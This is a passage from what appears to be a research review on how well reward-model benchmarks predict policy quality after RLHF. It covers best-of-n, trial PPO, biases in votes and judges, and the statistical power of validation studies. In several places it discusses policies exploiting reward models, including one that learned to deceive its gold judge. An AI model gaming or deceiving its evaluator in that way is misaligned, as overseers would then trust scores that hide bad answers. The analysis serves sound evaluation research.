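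A developer can also use the scores collected for best-of-n to calculate how often correct answers outscore incorrect ones within each prompt, and how widely the scores are spread. If two reward models tie at best-of-16, a clear difference on the first measure is a reason to prefer one of them. Neither best-of-n nor these measures can detect a problem that appears only in answers the starting policy never writes.

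Best-of-n results are most misleading when the candidate reward models come from different model families, when two of them are nearly tied, or when the developer plans to train for a long time. In those cases, the developer needs to run at least some reinforcement learning to choose between them.

### What a short training run adds

A trial run of reinforcement learning tests the reward model on answers that the policy has learned to write. It also tests the algorithm, the penalty and the scale of the rewards, so it can reveal a mismatch that best-of-n can't. The developer has to judge the policy by something other than the reward model's score, because that score usually rises whether or not the answers improve. The developer could also repeat best-of-n with answers from the end of the trial to check whether the reward model still picks good ones.

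Short runs favour reward models that improve the policy quickly, but an early lead may not last, as Razin and colleagues found with their proxies. Shum and colleagues saw a similar pattern when comparing their final reward model with unit tests, which check whether a fix works. The policy trained on the reward model's scores improved faster at first but less later. On the four additional sets of tasks, the two policies finished within 1.3 points of each other, so an early comparison would have exaggerated the reward model's advantage.

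A reinforcement learning run can be too short to distinguish good reward models from bad ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could fit their reinforcement learning curves with the same α for proxies of every size, varying only β. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, log d is zero, so the β term vanishes and the formula predicts the same gain for the smallest proxy as for one a thousand times larger. This is only a rough guide, because they doubt that the formula holds near the start. For best-of-n, α did change with size, so in their setup that method would have separated the proxies sooner than a brief PPO run.

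Removing the KL penalty may make a trial more informative. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early: the gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy should reach its peak and begin to decline in fewer steps. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Such a trial would also show how a reward model fails under strong optimization rather than how good the final policy will be.

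Hamidieh and colleagues propose a way to predict the result of training with a new reward model without running the training. They combine policies already trained with other reward models, weighting them so that the mixture best matches the new reward model's scores on a small sample of answers. Using five policies trained with smaller reward models from the Skywork series, they predicted the result of PPO with the 8-billion-parameter version. The mixture achieved the same reward as the trained policy and was closer to it than a second training run was. But all the policies had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the match in reward doesn't show whether the answers were any better. Like best-of-n, the method could also miss an exploit too rare to appear in the sample.

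## How far the downstream evaluations can be trusted

A validation study checks benchmark scores against an outcome that it treats as the truth, even though the voters, test programs, judge model or gold reward model used to measure that outcome make mistakes. Random mistakes can hide a real link between benchmark scores and policy quality. Mistakes that the benchmark and the outcome share can make a link appear where none exists, which is worse because the study then looks like a success.

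### How errors raise or lower a correlation

In an invented example with four reward models, two of them, X and Y, favour long answers. The people who labelled the benchmark also favour long answers, which adds 8 points to the benchmark scores of X and Y. The policies trained with X and Y write long answers, and the people who evaluate the policies like those too, which adds 8 points to the policies' measured quality.

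| Reward model | Benchmark score | True policy quality | Measured policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 62 | 52 | 52 |
| X | 70 | 48 | 56 |
| Y | 66 | 52 | 60 |
| Z | 58 | 48 | 48 |

The benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with measured quality and exactly 0 with true quality. A developer who trusts it picks X, which trains one of the two worst policies. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because the new voters would also favor long answers.

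Independent noise has the opposite effect. If R is the share of the variation in measured outcomes that is real, then on average

$$\rho_{\text{measured}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R}$$

When half of the variation is chance, a true correlation of 0.8 shows up as about 0.57. Averaging three repeated measurements raises R, the share of variation that is not chance, from 0.5 to 0.75, and raises the expected correlation to 0.69.

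*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found the first kind of error in practice. It compared language models' descriptions of their own behaviour with ratings by judge models and by people. The judge models' ratings agreed with the self-descriptions, but the human ratings of the same samples did not, so a study with only model judges would have wrongly validated the self-descriptions. Using several judges or reversing the order of the answers doesn't remove an error that all the judges share.

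### Votes

Votes come closest to measuring what RLHF is supposed to improve, but voters on a public site are self-selected and choose their own prompts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that users tend to prefer longer answers and that reward models can learn the same preference, which is the shared error in the example. The style-controlled scores that Frick and colleagues calculated remove only part of this error.

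Later work found more problems with Chatbot Arena's rankings. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used about 1.7 million past votes to show that a few hundred rigged votes could raise a model's rank, even if they didn't involve that model, because every vote affects other models' ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how the rankings became systematically unreliable as design choices and concessions to large providers accumulated. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing a few votes can change which models rank at the top, and cites a case study in which rankings shifted because some voters chose carelessly.

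Rigging and concessions to providers are unlikely to have affected the ratings of nine research policies that voters compared for one week. The ranking's sensitivity to a few votes is a more realistic concern. Each policy took part in about 2,000 votes, so changing a dozen of them would move its rating by 4 points, which is the full spread among the bottom four. Moving a policy from the bottom to the top, a gap of 44 points, would take more than a hundred changed votes. The correlation with benchmark scores is therefore more robust than the exact order of the policies.

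Careless voters mostly add noise. If a fifth of them click at random, a true preference of 55% appears as 54%.

### Tests with checkable answers

A program that marks answers right or wrong doesn't have a reward model's bias toward long or friendly answers, but it can still be wrong. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* points out that automatic checks in mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that unit tests for code are always incomplete.

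The bigger limitation is that these tests don't measure tone, clarity or helpfulness, which are much of what developers use RLHF to improve. Lai and colleagues' best policy improved only on conversation and open-ended requests, so if they had used only checkable tests, they would have concluded that their best judge hadn't improved the policy.

### Judge models

Language models used as judges tend to favour their own outputs, longer answers and whichever answer comes first, according to studies summarized in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026). Showing each pair in both orders deals with the order bias, but the length bias is harder to correct. In the study of 25 models, judges' ratings of a model's verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the raw length of its answers, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

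Judges favour their own answers and those of models similar to them. Researchers often stop a judge from grading its own answers, but this doesn't remove the bias towards similar models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had nine judges score 39 models' answers to difficult questions, and every judge gave higher scores to the models more similar to itself.

One reason is that models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would give 33%. The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Weaker models got credit for repeating the key's mistakes, especially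 if they came from the same company as the model that supplied the key, and stronger models lost credit for answering correctly where the key was wrong.

Using a judge from another company reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. More accurate models made more similar mistakes even when their developers and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against automatically treating a judge's agreement with another model as independent verification.

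The worst case for a validation study is a false claim that the benchmark's labels, the reward model and the final judge all mark as correct. A policy that learns to repeat the claim gets a high reward in training and a high score in the evaluation.

### Gold reward models

A gold reward model is right by definition within its experiment, so the result can be trusted only as far as it would also hold if people judged the policies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that experimenters generally make the gold model much larger than the proxies, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for any reward model to capture fully. Several validation studies lack this difference in size. Wen and colleagues used gold models and proxies of the same size, and ArmoRM, the gold model in both Princeton studies, has 8 billion parameters, no more than some of the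 reward models it was used to assess.

Policies can exploit a gold model just as they can exploit any other reward model. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a policy that had learned to deceive the gold judge also won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. The smaller judges had learned from the gold judge, so they could have the same weaknesses. When a policy exploits a weakness that the proxy shares with the gold judge, both scores rise together and the experiment shows no overoptimization, even if the answers are bad.

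The choice of gold model can also determine whether accuracy looks useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* replaced ArmoRM with a Skywork model, and that changed whether accuracy looked useful. Raychev and colleagues' results may also depend on their choice of gold judge, because it gave direct answers, as did the judges that came out ahead.

### One set of benchmarks, several outcomes

Kim, Kang and colleagues compared 16 benchmark designs with more than one outcome on the same mathematics problems. Their main outcome was the drift between a reward model's choices and actual correctness, which they call the degree of overoptimization, γ. Let x be the square root of the KL divergence under best-of-n, with n up to 1,024. Let f(x) be the gain in accuracy from always picking a correct answer when there is one, and g(x) the gain from picking with the reward model. Then

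$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where k is the largest value of x. A perfect reward model has a γ of 0, and one that picks at random has a γ of about 1. So γ is roughly the share of the possible gain that the reward model fails to deliver. It doesn't distinguish a reward model that goes wrong only at large n from one that was never much help.

Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scores for each reward model, so the researchers looked for a benchmark that could predict it. The table shows how well three benchmark designs and γ itself predicted the results for ten reward models used with the policy MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. The r² values are calculated from the published scores.

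| Predictor | r² with γ | r² with best-of-64 | r² with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's design | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Three correct and three incorrect answers, strict scoring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| The same six answers, pairwise scoring | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| γ itself | – | 0.99 | 0.75 |

Under strict scoring, a reward model gets credit for a problem only if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. Pairwise scoring gives credit separately for each of the nine pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Strict scoring is better at predicting γ and best-of-64, which are nearly the same measurement, but pairwise scoring is better at predicting PPO results. The same pattern held with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, although the gap under PPO was smaller (0.78 against 0.82).

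Kim, Kang and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on a stable learning signal than on a strictly correct ranking. They also see an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and they advise using γ to check benchmarks rather than as a target. γ explains only 75% of the variation in PPO results, so a benchmark that reproduced γ perfectly would also explain only 75%.

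The reversal rests on small differences. After PPO, the ten policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of 500 test problems, a range of 21 problems, while the best-of-64 results ranged from 26.2% to 56.2%. Noise could have moved the PPO correlations by more than the gap between the two scoring methods. The evidence that RewardBench's design failed is much clearer, since the design predicted none of the outcomes.

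They also tested their design on safety, using best-of-16 with nine reward models and 200 prompts. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify each answer as a refusal or not. RM-Bench's safety scores had a strong negative correlation with the results. Their design had a Spearman correlation above 0.6, but its r² was not significant. They attribute the instability to relying on a language model's judgement. But GPT-4o-mini was also used to separate good answers from bad ones in their safety benchmark, so any quirk in how it recognizes refusals would affect both the benchmark and the outcome. This could have given their design an advantage over RM-Bench.

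### When the training is at fault

Even a perfect evaluation would measure the combined effect of the reward model and the way the developer trained the policy. Razin and colleagues found that switching the training algorithm from RLOO to GRPO was enough to change the ranking of reward models.

Downstream results also depend on how a developer extracts the reward. Liu and colleagues found that their reasoning judges produced malformed output 5 to 10% of the time after learning to imitate the gold judge, and less than 1% of the time after reinforcement learning. A policy trained with the earlier version could have done badly because of missing scores, even if the judge's judgments were sound. The judges gave whole-number scores from 0 to 9, so to get a finer signal, the team averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Kim, Kang and colleagues had no PPO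 result with Llama-3-8B-Instruct for some of the reward models they tested, because those models score a solution step by step and the policy's answers were too hard to divide into steps.

Downstream results also depend on which checkpoint is reported. Some of Raychev and colleagues' story-writing policies peaked and then got worse. Readers would miss the decline in such a policy if only the best checkpoint were reported, and the peak if only the last one were.

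When a policy turns out badly, the reward model's own score helps to show whether the optimizer or the reward model is at fault. If the score hardly rises during training, the optimizer has failed to improve the policy by the reward model's standard, perhaps because the KL penalty was too strong or the scores were too close together. This gives little evidence about whether the standard was right. If the score rises while the outcome gets worse, the reward model is more likely to be at fault, as with the judge whose policy collapsed in Lai and colleagues' experiment.

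The right KL penalty depends on how widely a reward model's scores are spread, so identical settings don't make a comparison fair. It is fairer to try the same number of settings for each reward model and pick the best using prompts that the final evaluation doesn't include. Malik and colleagues did this in part by trying a second penalty.

### Safeguards in a recent experiment

Li, Wang and colleagues used several of these safeguards in *EnGRICH* (October 2026). They built four generative reward models from Google's Gemma 3 12B. One was rewarded only for correct verdicts, and the other three were also rewarded for giving good reasons, each by a different method. They then used each one to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO for 100 steps, with the same prompts and settings.

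Each reward model's verdicts decided a knockout tournament among eight answers to the same prompt, with an answer eliminated after two losses. The winner received a reward of 1, the last-placed answer 0, and the rest evenly spaced values in between, so all four reward models gave rewards on the same scale.

| Training of the reward model | Average on seven reward model benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
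|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Verdicts only | 67.44 | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.60 | 83.55 | 40.21 | 18.87 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.21 | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| EnGRICH | 70.32 | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

A program checks the IFEval answers, and language models independent of the reward models judge the answers on the other two tests. The AlpacaEval scores are also corrected for answer length.

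Whether the reward models helped depends on the test. Three of the four policies got worse on IFEval, but all four improved on the other two tests. The declines on IFEval were only four to seven of its 541 prompts, so they may be due to chance. The choice of reward model depends much less on the test. EnGRICH came first and RC-GRPO last on all three, as they did on the reward model benchmarks. This consistency is more convincing than it would be if judge models had scored all three tests, because a program and a judge model are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

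Li and colleagues tested their own method and report one result for each reward model. Two of the three tests use language models as judges, so a bias the judges share could raise both scores. Li and colleagues also don't show how the scores changed during training, and 100 steps may be too few for overoptimization to appear. Plotting each test score against training steps, alongside the reward model's score, would show whether the small falls on IFEval were noise or the start of a decline.

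## Statistical power and cost of validation studies

Seven or nine reward models are too few for a validation study to show much, even with a flawless measure of policy quality. Most published correlations that involve policy training come from samples about that small, and many are consistent with anything from a weak relationship to a nearly perfect one. A convincing study would need several times as many reward models, each with its own training run.

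### The data points are reward models

Frick and colleagues collected 12,190 votes, but their correlation has only nine data points, one for each policy.

*Personalized RewardBench* confuses the precision of its accuracy scores with evidence that those scores predict policy quality. Its appendix gives 95% intervals of about ±3 percentage points for each reward model's accuracy, based on 767 to 1,074 test pairs per subject area, and concludes that the rankings are "statistically robust". Those intervals show how much the accuracies might change with new test pairs. They don't show whether more accurate reward models train better policies, and the evidence on that question comes from six reward models from two developers.

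With six reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The benchmark's correlations were 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. A random ranking of the six models would produce a correlation at least that high 33% of the time for best-of-16 and 25% of the time for PPO.

The number of reward models in a study can overstate the evidence, because reward models from one developer often share data and methods and so probably share mistakes. Six of the 13 reward models in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* belong to one Skywork series, and the nine in the Arena experiment came from six developers.

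### How wide the intervals are

A correlation can't exceed 1, so the uncertainty around a high one is lopsided. The statistician Ronald Fisher's solution was to transform the correlation r into

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

where n is the number of data points. For the Arena experiment, r = 0.77 gives z = 1.02, and n = 9 gives a standard error of 0.41. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.22 to 1.82. Converted back, the interval for the correlation runs from 0.22 to 0.95.

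The table applies the same calculation to other studies, treating each reward model as one data point. The calculation is only approximate for Spearman correlations.

| Study | Method | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
| Zhang and colleagues (CARB) | GRPO | 17 | 0.77 | 0.46 to 0.91 |
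| Huo and colleagues (MRMBench) | PPO | 10 | 0.89 | 0.59 to 0.97 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues, fidelity | PPO | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy | PPO | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | PPO | 6 | 0.37 (Spearman) | −0.63 to 0.91 |
| Liu and colleagues (RM-Bench) | PPO | 4 | 0.55 | −0.87 to 0.99 |

Only the best-of-16 result with 113 reward models is precise. Those models are related to one another, but even if they were only as informative as 30 independent ones, the confidence interval would be 0.74 to 0.94.

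The formula assumes that the points form a roughly oval cloud with no extreme outliers. The 17 PPO policies break that assumption. Without the one reward model that scored 6.1 on the benchmark, the correlation falls to 0.21, which is outside the interval in the table. For samples like this, recomputing the correlation with each reward model left out in turn is more informative than any formula.

### How many reward models a study needs

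The probability that a study detects a real correlation is called its power. To have 80% power at the 5% significance level, a study needs about

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{z}\right)^2$$

reward models, where z is the transformed true correlation. That is 10 reward models for a true correlation of 0.8, 20 for 0.6, 47 for 0.4 and 194 for 0.2.

A study of nine reward models would detect a true correlation of 0.4 only about 18% of the time. With nine models, a correlation isn't significant until it reaches 0.67, so any study that did detect the true correlation would overestimate it. If journals and authors favour significant results, the published correlations from small studies will be too high on average.

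Failing to find a correlation is equally weak evidence that none exists. In the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, the correlation among the nine reward models that matched the policy was −0.26, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.49. This interval rules out a strong positive correlation for reward models of that kind, but not a moderate one.

### Noise from votes and from training

The nine policies in the Arena experiment span 44 points, so the best would win about 56% of its votes against the worst. Each score has an interval of about ±10 points. The votes can distinguish two policies only if they are at least roughly 13 points apart, and only one pair of neighbours in the ranking is that far apart. The votes therefore separate the top from the bottom but give little evidence about the order in between.

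Vote noise has little effect on the correlation. It accounts for about 23 of the roughly 304 squared points of variance in the nine scores, or 7%. Without this noise, an observed correlation of 0.77 would rise to about 0.80.

The intervals computed from the votes don't include random variation between training runs. Frick and colleagues trained one policy with each reward model and report no repeated runs. If training the same policy again typically moved its score by 10 points, a third of the variance between policies would be due to chance. The actual variation may well be smaller, since offline DPO on fixed pairs probably varies less between runs than PPO, and all nine reward models ranked the same sampled answers. Repeating the run once for two or three of the reward models would have given some idea of its size.

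*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* ran each combination of reward model and training setup three times, and the noise depended heavily on the setup. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts, its gains typically varied by 0.01 between repeated runs and by 0.04 between reward models, so a single run per reward model would have been nearly enough to compare them. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained on 1,969 WildChat prompts, the gains varied by 0.05 between repeated runs, while the three-run averages varied by only 0.03 between reward models, excluding the one that did serious harm. Independent noise of that size would produce such a spread even if all 12 reward models were equally good.

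But the noise may not be independent across reward models. With the Skywork gold model, repeated runs again varied enough to explain all the differences between the 12 harmless reward models. Yet accuracy still predicted those differences, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70, which would be very unlikely if they were pure chance. A plausible explanation is that runs with the same random seed rise and fall together, for example because they use the same prompts in the same order. Comparing reward models within a seed cancels these shared shifts. Checking this explanation would require results from the individual runs, because the published averages and standard deviations are not enough.

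Three runs with the harmful reward model, InternLM2's 1.8-billion-parameter one, changed the policy's gold reward on WildChat by an average of −0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.92. For three numbers to have that average and spread, at least one run must have lost less than 0.2, or even gained, while another lost more than 1.2. A study that trained only once might therefore have found little harm or a large loss.

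### Choosing a metric after seeing the results

The 0.77 in the Arena experiment is the highest of at least 74 correlations with the same nine scores. If 74 metrics were unrelated to each other and to the votes, the highest correlation would typically be about 0.76. The actual metrics overlap a great deal, so they are equivalent to far fewer unrelated ones. With ten unrelated metrics, the highest correlation would typically be 0.54.

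The 0.71 for overall accuracy, the obvious metric to choose beforehand, is a fairer summary. Its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.93.

A permutation test can correct for selecting the highest of 74 correlations without requiring an estimate of how much the metrics overlap. Researchers shuffle the nine policy scores among the reward models, recompute all 74 correlations, record the highest, and repeat this several thousand times. The recorded values show how high the best correlation gets by chance, and the observed maximum is convincing only if it exceeds 95% of them. Researchers can instead choose the metric with one set of reward models and test it on another, but nine reward models are too few to split usefully.

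Wen and colleagues compared ten ways of scoring a reward model and found that a newer rank correlation, ξ, generally did best. For best-of-n, its Spearman correlation with the outcome was 0.677, against 0.656 for accuracy. Redrawing the test answers alone shifted these figures by about 0.026 and 0.015, respectively. The 0.021 gap between the metrics is similar in size to these shifts, so it gives a developer no reason to switch.

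### Ninety pairs from ten reward models

The same study has a less obvious sample-size problem, because its 90 gold–proxy pairs come from only ten reward models. Swapping gold and proxy leaves the accuracy unchanged, so there are at most 45 different accuracies. Under PPO, all 90 outcomes come from ten trained policies, so one run that went badly by chance would distort 18 of them, nine with its reward model as the proxy and nine with it as gold.

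The PPO correlation of 0.64 would have an interval from 0.50 to 0.75 if the 90 pairs were treated as independent, and from 0.02 to 0.91 if the ten reward models were treated as the sample. The correct width is somewhere between the two, probably closer to the wider interval. The ranges that Wen and colleagues report for many of their results don't measure this uncertainty, because they come from redrawing the test set 64 times with the reward models and policies held fixed. Resampling whole reward models, along with every pair they belong to, would give a more accurate interval.

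Counting the Princeton experiment's 52 combinations of 13 reward models and four policies as 52 independent data points would be a similar mistake, because a correlation across them would still be based on only 13 reward models.

### Wide and narrow ranges of reward models

A correlation depends on which reward models a study includes, even if the relationship between accuracy and policy quality never changes. Suppose the relationship is linear with constant scatter. If a second study's benchmark scores are u times as spread out as the first's, the correlation changes from r to

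$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Halving the spread in reward model quality lowers a correlation of 0.87 to 0.66, and cutting the spread to a third lowers it to 0.51. Doubling the spread raises a correlation of 0.40 to 0.66. Comparing the correlation of 0.77 from nine leaderboard favourites with the 0.87 from 113 reward models of all qualities therefore reveals little about which benchmark is better.

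One extreme reward model can reverse the sign of a correlation. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* lists RewardBench 2 accuracies for 13 reward models used to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The Pearson correlation between these accuracies and the policy's gains is 0.50, but it falls to −0.31 without InternLM2's small reward model. The Spearman correlation across all 13 is −0.40, so the data could look moderately encouraging or moderately discouraging depending on which coefficient is used.

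Studies can reduce this problem by also reporting the typical prediction error, in points of policy quality. If a benchmark predicts results to within 3 points, that figure should stay about the same whether the study covers a wide or narrow range of reward models. A developer comparing candidates that differ by 1 point would then know that the benchmark can't help choose between them.

### What the experiments cost

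Adding a reward model to a best-of-n study takes little compute because every reward model can score the same answers. Wen and colleagues used 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts, about 3.5 million in total. An eleventh reward model would need another 3.5 million scores but no new answers.

Policy gradient training can't share answers in this way because each policy generates its own as it changes. Every combination of reward model, starting policy and seed needs a separate run. The main experiment in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, on UltraFeedback, used 13 reward models, 4 starting policies and 3 seeds, for 156 runs. Repeating it on WildChat with one policy took 39 more. The UltraFeedback runs generated about 78,000 answers each, or about 12 million in total. Each run used two or four H100 GPUs, even though the policies had only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

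Larger policies cost much more to train. Malik and colleagues needed 768 GPU hours for one PPO run with an 8-billion-parameter policy. At that rate, one run for each of 47 reward models would take about 36,000 GPU hours, and three seeds for each would take about 108,000. If a GPU hour cost $3, those experiments would cost roughly $108,000 and $325,000, which a large AI company could afford but most university groups could not.

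Offline DPO falls in between, because all the reward models can score the same answers but each still needs its own training run. Frick and colleagues were limited mainly by votes, which they could have spread over more policies. If the true correlation is 0.6 and training noise is small, 12,190 votes on nine policies give about a 36% chance of detecting that correlation. Spreading the same votes over 47 policies would halve the precision for each policy but raise the chance of detection to about 97%. The 38 extra training runs would cost money.

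### More reward models or more seeds?

Suppose a team can do 48 training runs and the true correlation between benchmark score and policy quality is 0.6. The table shows the power of different designs at two levels of noise. In the low-noise column, the variance between repeated runs is 7% of the true variance between reward models, which is about the ratio for the larger Llama policy on UltraFeedback. In the high-noise column, the two variances are equal.

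| Reward models | Runs for each | Power, low noise | Power, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 99% | 86% |
| 24 | 2 | 87% | 69% |
| 16 | 3 | 69% | 55% |
| 12 | 4 | 54% | 44% |

In both columns, adding reward models helps more than repeating runs, because a new reward model adds a data point, while a second run only makes an existing one more accurate. This holds even when half of the variation is due to chance. The team should still repeat a few runs, because otherwise it can't tell how much of the variation is due to chance and which column applies.

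Measuring regret requires spending the budget differently, because luck inflates the best result. In the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, two pairs of apparently identical setups differed by 0.8 and 1.3 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.8 points per run. With that much noise, choosing any one of nine equally good reward models would appear to produce a regret of about 1.1 points on average.

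The team could train one policy with each of 36 reward models and keep 12 runs in reserve. After this first round, it would retrain the benchmark's top pick and the three policies that looked best, three times each with new seeds, and calculate regret from the new runs alone. This would remove most of the effect of luck on the regret estimate. The first round would still have between 74% and 97% power to detect the correlation of 0.6, depending on the noise.

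One regret figure is a single observation, and few developers choose among 36 candidates. The team could draw many random sets of five reward models from its 36 and record, for each set, how much better the policy from the benchmark's top-ranked model scored than the average of the five policies. Noise doesn't inflate this difference, because the calculation doesn't rely on the highest observed policy score, which is partly luck.

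Benchmarks also need enough test items. Harm-aware accuracy had zero regret for the larger Llama policy, but this depended on a lead of two prompts out of 500. If a few prompts had gone the other way, the regret would have been 26%, and repeating the training runs more times wouldn't have prevented that.

### Paired prompts and small policies

Testing every policy on the same prompts makes comparisons much more precise at no extra cost. Suppose two policies each solve about 60% of 500 problems. If each policy gets a different set of problems, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 percentage points. If they get the same problems and their results differ on only one in ten, the standard error drops to 1.4 points. Reaching that precision with separate sets would take nearly five times as many problems. Using the same seeds for every reward model can also make comparisons more precise,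 if the researchers publish the results of each run.

Training small policies lets a developer run more validation experiments on the same budget. *Personalized RewardBench* trained its half-billion-parameter policy on four A6000 workstation GPUs. But the results may not carry over to the policy the developer cares about. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, the gains of the two Llama policies across the 13 reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.78, although one policy was about three times the size of the other. The gains of the larger Llama policy and the OLMo policy had a correlation of only 0.13. A small policy from the same family therefore looks like a reasonable stand-in, at least between 1 and 3 billion parameters, but one from another family could lead the developer to choose the wrong reward model.
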